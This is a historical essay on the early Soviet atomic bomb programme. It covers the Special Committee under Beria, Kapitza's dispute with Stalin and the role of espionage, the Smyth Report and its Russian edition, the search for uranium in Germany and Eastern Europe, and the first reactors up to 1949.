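
The edict put the whole project under a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Beria. Its members included Georgy Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan, the agency that planned the economy. Boris Vannikov had been in charge of munitions during the war, Pervukhin had dealt with uranium since 1943, and Avraamy Zavenyagin and Vasily Makhnev were experienced administrators. Only Kurchatov and Kapitza were scientists. The other scientists sat on a Technical Council that examined designs and research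 plans for the committee. They included Khlopin, who four years earlier had told the military that the proposal for a uranium bomb contained much fantasy.

The edict set up the First Chief Directorate under the committee to run the laboratories, design offices and factories. Vannikov gave up his post as munitions commissar to head it. The committee had ten days to recommend which existing institutes and plants the directorate should take over.

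Agencies in the planned economy normally had to argue with the planners for labour and materials. For the directorate, the Special Committee decided how much money, how many workers and what supplies were needed, and Gosplan had to enter the result in the plan as special expenditures. The State Bank financed construction directly. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, who would otherwise have checked the numbers.

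The edict also barred any organization or individual from interfering in the directorate's work, or even asking for information about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee. This protected the project's secrecy, but it also meant that a minister who had lost a factory to the project could not demand to know why. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, describes the Special Committee's authority as practically unlimited. The Special Committee held more than 140 meetings and lasted until June 1953, when the party leadership abolished it in the same session in which it had Beria arrested.

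The edict ordered the committee to organize a broad geological survey for uranium at home and to exploit deposits abroad, including in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Neither Hiroshima nor the spies could provide uranium, but Stalin could order mining in those two countries because his armies had reached them during the war.

Point 13 made Beria responsible for organizing foreign intelligence work to obtain fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs. It also gave him control of all such work, including that of military intelligence. Merkulov and the head of military intelligence each received a copy of only this point. Beria now directed both the people who collected the secrets and the people who used them. For most of the war different men had held these two jobs, since Molotov had overseen the uranium work until December 1944.

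### Stalin's instructions to Kurchatov, and Kapitza's objections

Stalin received Kurchatov in the Kremlin on 25 January 1946, from 7:30 to 8:30 p.m., with Molotov and Beria present. Kurchatov recorded the meeting in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin* (1946). Stalin told him that small-scale work was not worth the time and that he should proceed "on a Russian scale", with the utmost help from the state. He also told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways or polish the result. Stalin said that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, had been crude at first. He wanted to make full use of German people, equipment and factories.

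Stalin then turned to the scientists' living conditions, saying they were too modest to notice how badly they lived. Although the country had suffered greatly, he said, it could always afford to let several thousand people live well, and several thousand "better than very well", with their own country houses and cars. Ordinary people were still living on ration cards. When the government founded the weapons bureau KB-11 that spring, its staff received high wages, larger rations and good housing, according to Goncharov and colleagues. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Stalin as telling Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused."

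Alongside this generosity, the notes record a question about the usefulness of Kapitza's work and misgivings about whether he and three other leading physicists, including Ioffe, were working for the good of the motherland.

Kapitza had given Stalin reasons to ask. He had spent thirteen years at Cambridge and was used to speaking his mind to politicians. The New York Review of Books reported in 1990, after a Moscow publisher brought out his letters, that he had written to Stalin on 3 October 1945 complaining about how Beria treated scientists. He wrote that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, and that the state would one day have to give scientists a similar rank. As that was not yet possible, he asked to leave the project.

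Stalin did not release Kapitza, so Kapitza wrote to him again on 25 November. He complained that Beria, Malenkov and Voznesensky behaved on the Special Committee "like supermen", and compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He also objected that the project was following the American path without imagination, and thought that scientists should look for a cheaper and quicker one. He added that Beria was welcome to see the letter, and Stalin showed it to him.

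Two months later, Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways. Kurchatov's notes do not connect this with Kapitza's letter, but it was a plain rejection of Kapitza's proposal. It was a reasonable choice for a leader in a hurry. The American method was extravagant, but it had produced working bombs, and nobody knew whether the cheaper route Kapitza wanted existed or how long it would take to find.

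Holloway says that Kapitza withdrew from the Special Committee, but Kapitza's son told PBS that the authorities dismissed him, first from the committee and then from his institute. Beria asked permission to arrest Kapitza. Stalin refused, saying that he would remove Kapitza himself but that Beria was not to touch him. In August 1946 Stalin signed a decree dismissing Kapitza as director of his institute, officially because of faults in a process for making oxygen. Beria spread a rumour that Kapitza had refused to work on the bomb out of disloyalty, and in the West this became a story of refusal on moral grounds. But in his letters Kapitza objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, not to building a Soviet bomb.

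Kapitza's complaint about the status of scientists contrasts with the view of a later Soviet physicist, Evgeny Velikhov. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote Velikhov, who concluded from the Special Committee's minutes that no government had ever handed power to scientists so completely, with Kurchatov saying what was needed and Beria turning it into orders. Kapitza and Velikhov could both be right. Kurchatov got nearly everything he asked for, but he had no protection if he failed, and Kapitza lost his institute for asking for respect as well as resources.

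### Three changes in the same month

August 1945 brought three changes at once. The bomb had worked in public, the United States had shown that it had the weapon and would drop it on cities, and the war had ended. Each could have affected Stalin's decision to launch the crash programme, which people often attribute to Hiroshima. An account of the demonstration's effect should exclude what peace would have brought anyway.

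Peace certainly made the programme easier. Goncharov and colleagues write that the war had until then absorbed all the country's resources. Vannikov's transfer is a good example, since Stalin could hardly have spared his munitions commissar in 1943. But resources started to become available before the decree. According to the review of Holloway's book, demobilization and industry's return to civilian work began in May and June 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov were still planning little more than a larger laboratory.

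A better argument for the importance of peace is that Stalin also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines after the war. He expected another world war in twenty or thirty years and had seen his own forces fight the last one with little help from science. The bomb would very likely have received a share of that money even without Hiroshima. But Stalin was funding technologies that other countries had shown to work during the war, as Germany had with rockets and the Allies with radar, and the atomic bomb was not among them until August 1945.

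The proof that a bomb worked changed the Soviet leadership's orders. In 1942 and again in 1943, the State Defense Committee had asked for a report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The edict of August 1945 provided for developing and producing one, and gave the project a claim on the whole economy before Soviet scientists had built even an experimental reactor. Kurchatov probably had few doubts left by then, as engineers had begun to design a plutonium reactor that spring. Certainty made the difference for the politicians, who had to take labour and steel away from a ruined country.

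But certainty that the bomb worked does not alone explain the hurry. Stalin did not expect war soon, and he kept reducing his army through 1946 and 1947. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders thought their country would most likely be the next American target, which is hard to reconcile with that demobilization. Fuchs's reports gave Stalin another reason for calm, because they showed how few bombs the Americans had. Carnegie Quarterly gives the number as nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

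Stalin worried, according to Holloway, that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. The danger was immediate because negotiations were already under way. According to a New York Times review excerpted on the teaching page *Hiroshima and the Cold War*, he "is said to have told" Kurchatov that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance. The wording is third-hand, but it fits the harder line he took in diplomacy after the bombing so that the Americans would not think he was frightened. A leader who knew only that bombs were possible, and who expected the next war in the 1960s, could have built one slowly, but the American monopoly gave Stalin a reason to hurry.

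Some Russian accounts put the turning point earlier. Lev Ryabev, the last minister in charge of the Soviet atomic industry, dated it to December 1944, when Beria took over the uranium work. That change improved the project's management, but Beria had already been in charge for five months when he made his modest request of May 1945, so his arrival cannot explain the scale of what followed in August.

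The proof cannot be completely separated from the threat, because Stalin never knew for certain that a bomb worked without also knowing that a rival had it. The closest they came to being separate was in the thirteen days between Truman's remark and Hiroshima, when Stalin may have known of a successful test but had not seen the weapon used. He did not order a crash programme in those days, which suggests that a private report of success was not enough. But the period was very short, he spent most of it at a conference in Germany, and nobody knows how much he understood.

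The end of the war is not fully separate from the bomb either, because the bomb helped bring it about. Historians dispute how much it helped, and Hasegawa rejects the common American view that it was decisive. Whatever its share, some of the people and factories that peace released in August were free partly because of the bomb.

### How the explosions made the spies easier to believe

Hiroshima ended any remaining suspicion that the reports from Britain and America were a trap. The weapon the agents had described was real, even if they had got other things wrong, and the Americans had spent a great deal of money on it.

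The agents had also been right that the Americans were about to test a plutonium bomb, though wrong about its power. Beria could therefore conclude that his sources were honest, but not that all their figures were accurate.

The explosions also made Fuchs's June 1945 report on the plutonium bomb more valuable. When he described the bomb, nobody had ever set one off, so even an accurate report might have described a design that would fail. The Americans then exploded that design in New Mexico and over Nagasaki, which showed that it worked. This made it less risky to copy the American bombs as closely as possible, as the project's leaders decided to do in 1946. Had the Americans never tested the design, Kurchatov would have been risking scarce plutonium on their untried calculations.

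Espionage also made the news of the bombings more useful to Kurchatov. Newspaper readers in Moscow could learn that two Japanese cities had been destroyed, but not how the bombs were built. Kurchatov had a stolen report describing the design used at Nagasaki, so the explosion there showed him that this design worked. Neither the report nor the explosion would have been nearly as useful to him alone, so any time he saved by copying the design came from both.

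The evidence that Soviet leaders trusted their intelligence more after Hiroshima is indirect. It consists of what they ordered, beginning with point 13, and how quickly they acted on it. Soviet diplomats in Tokyo visited the ruins, and the USSR Embassy in Japan's *Atomic Bomb* (1945), a collection of their descriptions and translated press reports, went to Stalin and Beria on 22 November, three months after the decree, so it can only have confirmed a decision already made.

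Six days later, Beria reported to Stalin on an attempt to question Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked on the American project and had since returned to Copenhagen. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (Beria, 1945) explains that Bohr was known to favour the international exchange of scientific results, so Beria had sent a group of his people to Denmark under a pretext. Bohr's answers went to Kurchatov. In his evaluation that December, Kurchatov (1945) described one remark, about how effectively a bomb uses its uranium, as important. He recommended that three Soviet theorists, Lev Landau, Arkady Migdal and Isaak Pomeranchuk, work through it themselves.

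## August 1945 to 1946: What the published Smyth Report gave Soviet scientists

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, while Japan was still at war, the US government published a book about how it had made the bombs. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and consultant to the Manhattan Project, had been writing it on Groves's orders since the spring of 1944, in an office under round-the-clock armed guard. The government edition sold for thirty-five cents, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). Princeton University Press published another edition in September, and it spent three months on the New York Times bestseller list.

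Smyth and Groves wanted the book for different reasons. Smyth wrote it for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, and in the last chapter he argued that the people of a free country should debate what to do with such weapons. Groves wanted to control what the people who had worked for him said, since reporters would soon be questioning them. Once the official account was in print, they could repeat anything in it but had to keep quiet about the rest. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that he also had Smyth name more of the participants because he feared that scientists who felt slighted would claim credit in public and give away secrets in the process.

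Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took more persuading. On 2 August he met Groves; James Conant, the Harvard president who helped to run the project; and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America. Chadwick could not see why the Americans wanted to publish a report, and the manuscript alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded Chadwick that a report might be necessary to protect the essential facts. Stimson wrote in his diary, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), that a carefully prepared statement was "the lesser evil" because it might "take the stage away from the others". Truman gave final approval on 9 August.

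### The rule for what Smyth could print

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on written conditions for what to include. A piece of information had to be important for understanding the project as a whole, or else of real scientific interest and useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these tests:

- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, combined with the knowledge that the project had succeeded;
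- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The second test let Smyth print facts that any good physicist could work out once Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked. The last test in effect limited the time a published fact could save another country to a year's work for a small team, and saving that much might not shorten the whole project at all.

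But fifteen scientists in a college could not discover which kinds of factory worked without building them. Groves let this general picture through because he thought anyone could piece it together from the newspapers.

Groves was much stricter about practical work. In April 1945 Smyth told Oppenheimer that all discussion of ordnance, the engineering of the weapon itself, had to be cut except for a general statement of the problem. Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, reasoning that the average scientist could not do such work without materials that were impossible to get. Scientists without the materials could not have used the information, so his reasoning makes more sense if he was thinking of governments, which could get the materials but not easily the knowledge. Smyth admitted that he was not entirely clear how to apply the criterion.

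Oppenheimer sent back a list of corrections, many of them about the history of implosion, and the censors then cut all mention of implosion from the book. The published chapter on the bomb covers little after April 1943. Wellerstein counts only two paragraphs on Hanford, despite its great cost, and concludes that the report omits more than it reveals. For years afterwards, chemists and metallurgists who thought Smyth had left out their work sent him angry letters.

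### What the book told a follower

Even from the table of contents, a planner could see which routes the Americans had pursued to the end and in what order the problems had come up. Three of the thirteen chapters of Smyth's book follow the plutonium work from Chicago in 1942 to June 1945. Three more cover uranium separation: a general chapter, one on gaseous diffusion and one on the electromagnetic method. The centrifuge, which Soviet physicists had expected to be the best method, has no chapter of its own.

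The stolen papers had already pointed Kurchatov towards diffusion and plutonium. But the British report among them described what physicists in 1941 expected to work, before anyone had built a plant, whereas the Smyth Report described what the Americans had built and run.

The Smyth Report also gave Soviet planners a sense of scale. In a talk about his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (Carnegie Council, 2010), the historian Michael Gordin said that Soviet agents had obtained about 1,000 pages of very pertinent material, but that none of it showed how big the factories had to be. In his account, Soviet planners learned from public sources how many plants they needed and the basic order of the processes. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a symposium on Gordin's book, agree that the Smyth Report showed the scope and general direction of a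 successful programme.

Gordin overstates the contrast between espionage and the Smyth Report when he says that the agents supplied only the basic idea of implosion and left Soviet scientists to work out the rest. Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945. The contrast is much more accurate for the factories, where Soviet intelligence had few sources and the report supplied information that Moscow lacked.

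| Subject | Smyth Report | Soviet agents, by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to fissile material | The routes that had worked, in outline | The same routes, in reports that Beria did not fully trust |
| Scale of the plants | In general terms | Little |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | Mostly cut | Some properties of plutonium, few practical methods |
| The failure of the gun design with plutonium | Nothing | Reported by both Fuchs and Hall |
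| Implosion | Nothing | A detailed description |
| Soviet readers | Anyone who could find a copy | A small number of senior scientists |

The Smyth Report was most useful on how to organize the production of fissile material, while Soviet agents were strongest on the design of the bomb. This was partly because Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and partly because Groves's censors guarded that laboratory's work most closely.

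Soviet scientists could also learn from what the Smyth Report left out. The Shepherd Express review of Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* quotes his remark that knowing you are not supposed to know something is often as valuable as knowing what it is. Readers who understood the subject well enough to notice an omission could infer what the censors wanted to keep secret. Kurchatov could go further because he had some of the omitted information from espionage.

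### The Russian edition and the sentence about poisoning

Soviet translators had a Russian text of the Smyth Report in type by mid-November 1945. On 30 January 1946, five days after Stalin met with Kurchatov, the state publisher for railway transport issued it in Moscow as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (Smyth, 1946), printing about 30,000 copies. Many went to the scientists and engineers of the Soviet project, who consulted the book when they ran into obstacles.

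Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* having a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in 1946, after someone brought it into his labour camp. Soon afterwards he was in Moscow's Butyrka prison, where the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky ran a scientific society of about ten prisoners and asked him for a talk. Solzhenitsyn spoke about the report, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. Historians treat his book with caution, but the story fits what they know about how widely the translation circulated.

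In September 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian text with the American editions and was worried by a sentence about the reactors at Hanford. According to the Army's first version, about a thousand copies of which were printed for release in August 1945, an unforeseen "poisoning effect" had very nearly prevented the reactors from operating. Poisoning here means that some fission products absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. Groves considered this a borderline secret and let it into the August version, but the Princeton edition of September left it out.

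The translators named the Princeton edition as their main source and included its small changes. Yet the Russian book also contained the sentence about poisoning, word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail, and that the Americans had to regard the information as compromised.

By removing the sentence, the Americans may have shown Soviet readers that it mattered, and people often tell the story as a lesson in how censorship backfires. But it is also possible that nobody in Moscow noticed the deletion. The translators could have started with the August version, which was available first, and then revised their text against the Princeton edition without taking the sentence out. They could also have found it in the British edition of 1945, which kept it.

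The sentence was a useful warning. An engineer who knew that an unexpected problem had almost stopped the American reactors could look for it before it appeared, but would still have to find the cause and the remedy, which the sentence did not give.

### A book that Kurchatov could hand out

Given Soviet secrecy rules, the most important thing about the Smyth Report may have been that it was public. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Beria and Kurchatov let only the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies see the stolen material, and that each reader had to sign a promise not to pass it on. Kurchatov could not judge all of it himself, so specialists such as Kikoin, Khariton and the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar saw the parts they needed, but most of the project's scientists saw none of it. When the extent of the spying came out in the late 1980s, many Soviet physicists were shocked,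 because they had thought the story was American propaganda.

The stolen papers also took a great deal of work to use. They were in English, they arrived haphazardly, and some were badly out of date. Beria did not trust them, so he had scientists check the same results repeatedly, sometimes in parallel laboratories whose staff did not know of each other. The Smyth Report may have left things out, but it was one coherent account of a project that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown to work.

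The Smyth Report gave Kurchatov a source he could name in meetings. He could use it to show a factory manager why the country needed a reactor, or to tell a chemist how a task fitted into the project, without endangering an agent. There is no record of how often he did this. But the project was growing fast and had to teach newcomers what they were building, and Gordin describes the Russian translation as a kind of basic manual for them.

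### Twenty-two questions for Niels Bohr

While the Russian edition was being prepared for print, Beria's intelligence service tried to get more information from Bohr. It sent Yakov Terletsky, a Moscow physicist, who told Bohr that he was passing through Copenhagen and that people at Moscow University still remembered Bohr's lectures warmly. They met at Bohr's institute on 14 and 16 November 1945. *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), the Soviet record of the meetings, lists 22 questions and Bohr's answers.

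Bohr gave his most definite answers on matters that Smyth had already published, such as which methods the Americans had used to separate uranium and what kind of reactor they had built. He warned Terletsky not to expect much on the engineering, because he had taken no part in it, had never visited a plant, and did not know the size of any of the equipment. When Terletsky pressed him for exact numbers on fission, he said he couldn't give them. He also said he did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which suggests that he was either being very cautious or had little useful information to give.

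One question was whether fission products slow a reactor down, the subject of the sentence that Princeton had dropped. Bohr confirmed that these products build up but did not suggest that they had almost stopped the American reactors. A Soviet reader would have learned more from the August version of the Smyth Report. The last question touched on compression, which the censors had kept out of the book and Fuchs had described to Moscow. Bohr's answer revealed nothing about implosion.

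Kurchatov's evaluation fits this reading. He divided the questions into two groups, one about the main directions of the work and the other about physical data and constants. He reported definite answers only to the first group, and noted that Kikoin was completely satisfied with what Bohr had said about separating uranium. Kikoin was in charge of diffusion, and must have been relieved to hear from a physicist of Bohr's standing that the Americans really used it. Beria might also have suspected the Smyth Report, because it was an official American publication, so Bohr's independent confirmation was useful even when he added nothing new.

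Some sources rate the meetings more highly. A letter to The New York Review of Books, drawing on a 1994 Russian television programme, describes three meetings, the first at the Soviet embassy. It says that Bohr gave insight into questions that were troubling the bomb's designers, and that Kurchatov considered the material valuable. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that Kurchatov prepared the questioning himself to exploit the Western scientists' idealism. The record shows that the questions were carefully prepared, but this doesn't mean the answers were useful, and the one remark by Bohr that Kurchatov singled out still needed analysis.

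Bohr also told Terletsky that any country without the secret could very quickly discover it for itself, and that only international control could protect the world from atomic bombs.

### Did the Americans give away too much?

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project, complained that the report had shown other nations the road they would have to take. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission that took over the atomic programme from the Army, called its publication a serious breach of security. Five years later, President-elect Eisenhower objected that it had even given the locations of the plants. Their case rests on the value of knowing which approach to take, which Groves's rule missed. A country with that knowledge will work out the details as it goes along, but without it may spend years on the wrong approach, even if it has many of the details.

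Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French atomic programme, went further than most of the Smyth Report's critics, calling its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work. He argued that nothing matters more in a wide field of research than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought the Americans were right to publish, because public demand for information would otherwise have led to uncontrolled leaks.

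Groves's defenders make much the same argument. The physicist von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, stresses that the report marked the line between what people could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It is harder to say whether the general picture would have come out soon without the report. Wellerstein notes that in the first week after Hiroshima, newspapers all over America printed nearly the same stories, because the Army had supplied them, and that much independent reporting began only with the Smyth Report. But it is hard to believe that the Army could have controlled the news for a year as it did for that week, since two enormous factory towns were full of people who now knew what they had been making.

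Many of the scientists thought the argument came too late. In a statement that Time printed in 1945, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago said that the greatest secret had been that the bomb was possible, and that the Smyth Report had since revealed much of the rest. The group was arguing that too little remained secret to justify tight controls on research, not criticizing the report, so it had a reason to make the remaining secrets sound small.

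The work of a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania gives some idea of how far the book could take a capable reader. They had worked on radar and sonar during the war, but not on the bomb. They held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report, turned their notes into a textbook, and submitted it for publication in 1946. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that security concerns delayed it until 1948, and that the group agreed to drop a discussion of implosion, then one of the project's most sensitive secrets. Censors had removed implosion from Smyth's book, but within about a year these outsiders were writing about it. They may have picked up a hint, since they lived in a country full of people who had worked on the bomb. Still, their work suggests that Soviet theorists, who were at least as good, might have thought of implosion without Fuchs.

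The historian Barton Bernstein says in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues that it remains rather unclear how much time the report saved the Soviet project. It came too late to affect the choice of plutonium, since work on a production reactor had already begun. It was probably worth more to France, which had no comparable network of spies. In the Soviet Union, it must have mainly helped the many people who were not allowed to see the stolen papers. Without it, Kurchatov would have had to write his own manual for them or leave them uninformed, and he could have written one. That suggests the report saved months rather than years, though nobody has the evidence to give a figure.

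Answering a question after his talk, Gordin said that the Soviet Union got a very long way with public information and would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without espionage. He did not say how much longer, and in his reply to the symposium he wrote that he resists counterfactual reasoning and that his book does not speculate about how things could have turned out. His remark also depends on the Smyth Report having been published. If Groves had published nothing, the stolen papers would have been the only guide to the American factories as well as to the American bomb, and losing them would have set Kurchatov back further. Even with the report, Kurchatov would have lacked Fuchs's description of a bomb that had worked if there had been no espionage. The Pennsylvania physicists had shown that outsiders could write about implosion, but they never had to build a working implosion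 bomb.

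## 1945 to 1949: Uranium, reactors and the delays in making plutonium

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had only traces of plutonium, so even a perfect drawing of the Nagasaki bomb would have been of little use. To make more plutonium, Kurchatov needed new industries, each supplying the next: uranium mines, a factory for very pure uranium metal, a production reactor, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and a works to shape it into bomb parts.

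The main weakness in the Soviet effort to make plutonium was the shortage of uranium. Laboratory No. 2 had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The experimental reactor that Kurchatov wanted to build first would need about 46 tonnes of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor about 150.

### The search for uranium

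The American and British governments wanted to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium ore. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's Combined Development Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Groves claimed about 90 percent in December 1945, but that figure combined uranium with thorium, another possible nuclear fuel.

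Both figures cover only known deposits. Before the war uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. It is fairly plentiful, though Groves thought it was rare, and his monopoly could last only until other governments went prospecting. Gordin nevertheless believes the monopoly hampered the Soviet project significantly. Finding and opening a mine takes years, and Kurchatov needed uranium at once.

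Early in 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme. Officials at first refused, but Groves had them approve the order because Moscow might have inferred from a refusal that uranium mattered. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union received ten kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, far too little for a reactor.

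Germany had much more. It had seized Belgian stocks during the war, and the Auer company refined uranium at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. American aircraft bombed that plant on Groves's orders. American troops also removed about 1,000 tonnes of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet occupation zone. Holloway says Soviet intelligence knew about the removal.

On 23 March 1945, more than four months before Hiroshima, Beria suggested to Stalin that teams should search Germany for atomic technology and the people who made it. About 40 Soviet nuclear scientists eventually went, when Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff, and Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months. Soviet foreign intelligence seems to have given them little guidance. Kikoin remembered that Zavenyagin, who led the main team, asked him on the plane which German institutes might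 be worth visiting.

Kikoin and Khariton, dressed as secret police colonels, found their uranium mostly by persistence. At a former paint factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had been experimenting with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of it, but not where. Soviet counter-intelligence arrested a Rohes manager, who at first refused to name the place but said after a night of interrogation that it was Neustadt. About twenty German towns had that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the two physicists visited nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe. In a leather tannery's warehouse there, they found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in barrels, next to the barrels of lead used for tanning.

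Another team found nearly 100 tonnes in the ruins of the Oranienburg plant. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the searchers had brought back a total of 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds, and that this had substantially changed the situation. The material was enough to start both the experimental reactor and the first production reactor.

Khariton later said that, in Kurchatov's opinion, the German uranium had saved a year. Holloway takes this to mean a year on the first reactor, while Oleynikov applies it to the whole project. The narrower claim is easier to believe. The new mines in Eastern Europe yielded only about 60 tonnes of uranium in 1946, and much of that would still have been being refined in December, so without the German oxide the experimental reactor would almost certainly have been delayed until 1947. But engineers had started to design the production reactor in March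 1946, long before the experimental one worked, and the mines were growing quickly. Without the German uranium, the bomb itself might therefore have been delayed by less than a year.

Even so, the saving was large, and the physicists had secured it in May and June 1945, when the project was still small.

### Mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe

Captured uranium oxide could start the reactors but not keep them supplied. The Soviet Union had some known deposits in Central Asia, but in April 1945 the mines there employed only 565 people, including builders. There were no roads or housing, and in the Pamir Mountains donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down the paths. These details come from *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), an economist's study based on Russian histories and memoirs.

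In May 1945 the State Defense Committee set up Combine No. 6 to mine these deposits. Its first director, Boris Chirkov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him the Americans expected a Soviet bomb in ten to fifteen years and would need about five to arm their own air force fully. According to Chirkov, Kurchatov had assured the Politburo that he could build a bomb within those five years if he had uranium. Stalin's remarks about American bombs mean that the conversation took place after Hiroshima. If Chirkov remembered it correctly, Kurchatov himself thought everything else depended on getting ore.

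Combine No. 6 produced concentrate containing 66 tonnes of uranium in 1947 and 200 tonnes in 1949. By early 1950 it employed more than 18,000 people. Ore from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland contained far more uranium, 209 tonnes in 1947 and 979 tonnes in 1949. These countries provided about four-fifths of the combined total from 1947 to 1949. The old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia had not been expected to yield much, and Soviet prospectors discovered only in 1946 how large the deposits were in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the German side of the border.

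Groves's monopoly therefore failed mainly because Stalin controlled territory that nobody had properly surveyed.

### Miners, prisoners and German specialists

Most of the people in the Soviet project worked in mining, prospecting or construction. An official count in 1951 found more than 600,000 people involved. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more prospected for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. Construction employed over 200,000. The remaining 100,000 or so worked in places such as the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium centre. The count overstates the number of people who built the first bomb, because it was made two years after the first test, when uranium output was much higher.

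Many of the builders were prisoners. In 1947 and 1948, about 45,000 people worked on building Combine No. 817, the plutonium centre at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city in the Urals. Shamberg says most were labour-camp inmates. Another 7,000 prisoners helped to build the main enrichment plant, near Sverdlovsk. Workers there slept about 150 to a barrack and at first did almost everything by hand, because construction machinery began to arrive only in 1947. If prisoners exceeded the daily quota by a set margin, that day counted as three days of their sentence.

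Groves had doubted that the damaged Soviet economy could support an atomic industry. In Gordin's view, he correctly identified the obstacles that most slowed the Soviet project, including the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry. But he did not account for Stalin's ability to take labour and materials from a hungry population and strip factories from occupied countries.

The German specialists had less effect than Western writers supposed in the 1950s. Shamberg writes that about 200 came at first and that there were about 300 by the end of 1948. Oleynikov gives almost 300 for a single institute by the late 1940s, so the total may have been higher. Some went willingly, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had separated the isotopes of neon by diffusion. He doubted that he could compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Others had little choice.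 Two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms invited Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the Auer company, to Berlin for what was supposed to be a few days of discussions, but he was not able to return home for ten years.

The Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from the design of the bomb, although Beria asked the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build it. Von Ardenne realized that anyone who did so would never be allowed to go home, and proposed that his institute work on enrichment instead. Beria's committee agreed after half an hour's discussion. Hertz's group also worked on enrichment, so most of the German effort went into enriched uranium, which the first Soviet bomb did not contain.

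Riehl was the important exception, because he worked on the plutonium route. At the Elektrostal factory near Moscow he helped turn uranium oxide into metal pure enough for a reactor, which Soviet industry had made only in kilogram amounts before the end of the war. After the 1949 test he became the only German to be made a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

### From the first reactor to the first plutonium

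In September 1945 the Special Committee's Technical Council decided that plutonium from graphite reactors was the most important route to a bomb. By December 1946 Kurchatov finally had enough pure uranium and graphite to finish the experimental reactor in Moscow, and on 25 December it produced the first chain reaction in continental Europe. Beria came to see it run and, according to Holloway, asked, "Is that it?", and how he could be sure it was working.

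The reactor reassured people who were more trusting than Beria. Pervukhin wrote in his memoirs that it gave everyone confidence that they were on the right course. It also gave the designers of the production reactor measurements they needed. They already knew from the Smyth Report and stolen papers that a large graphite reactor could work, but they still had to find out how their own uranium and graphite behaved.

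The production reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached its planned power twelve days later. Vannikov and Kurchatov had moved close to the site and stayed for more than a year while the builders installed the reactor and the operators learned to run it. According to Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, the main problems were corrosion of the aluminium linings and fuel coatings, swelling and damage in the uranium, and leaks of cooling water into the graphite. After each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 there were so many leaks that they shut the reactor down to replace all the linings.

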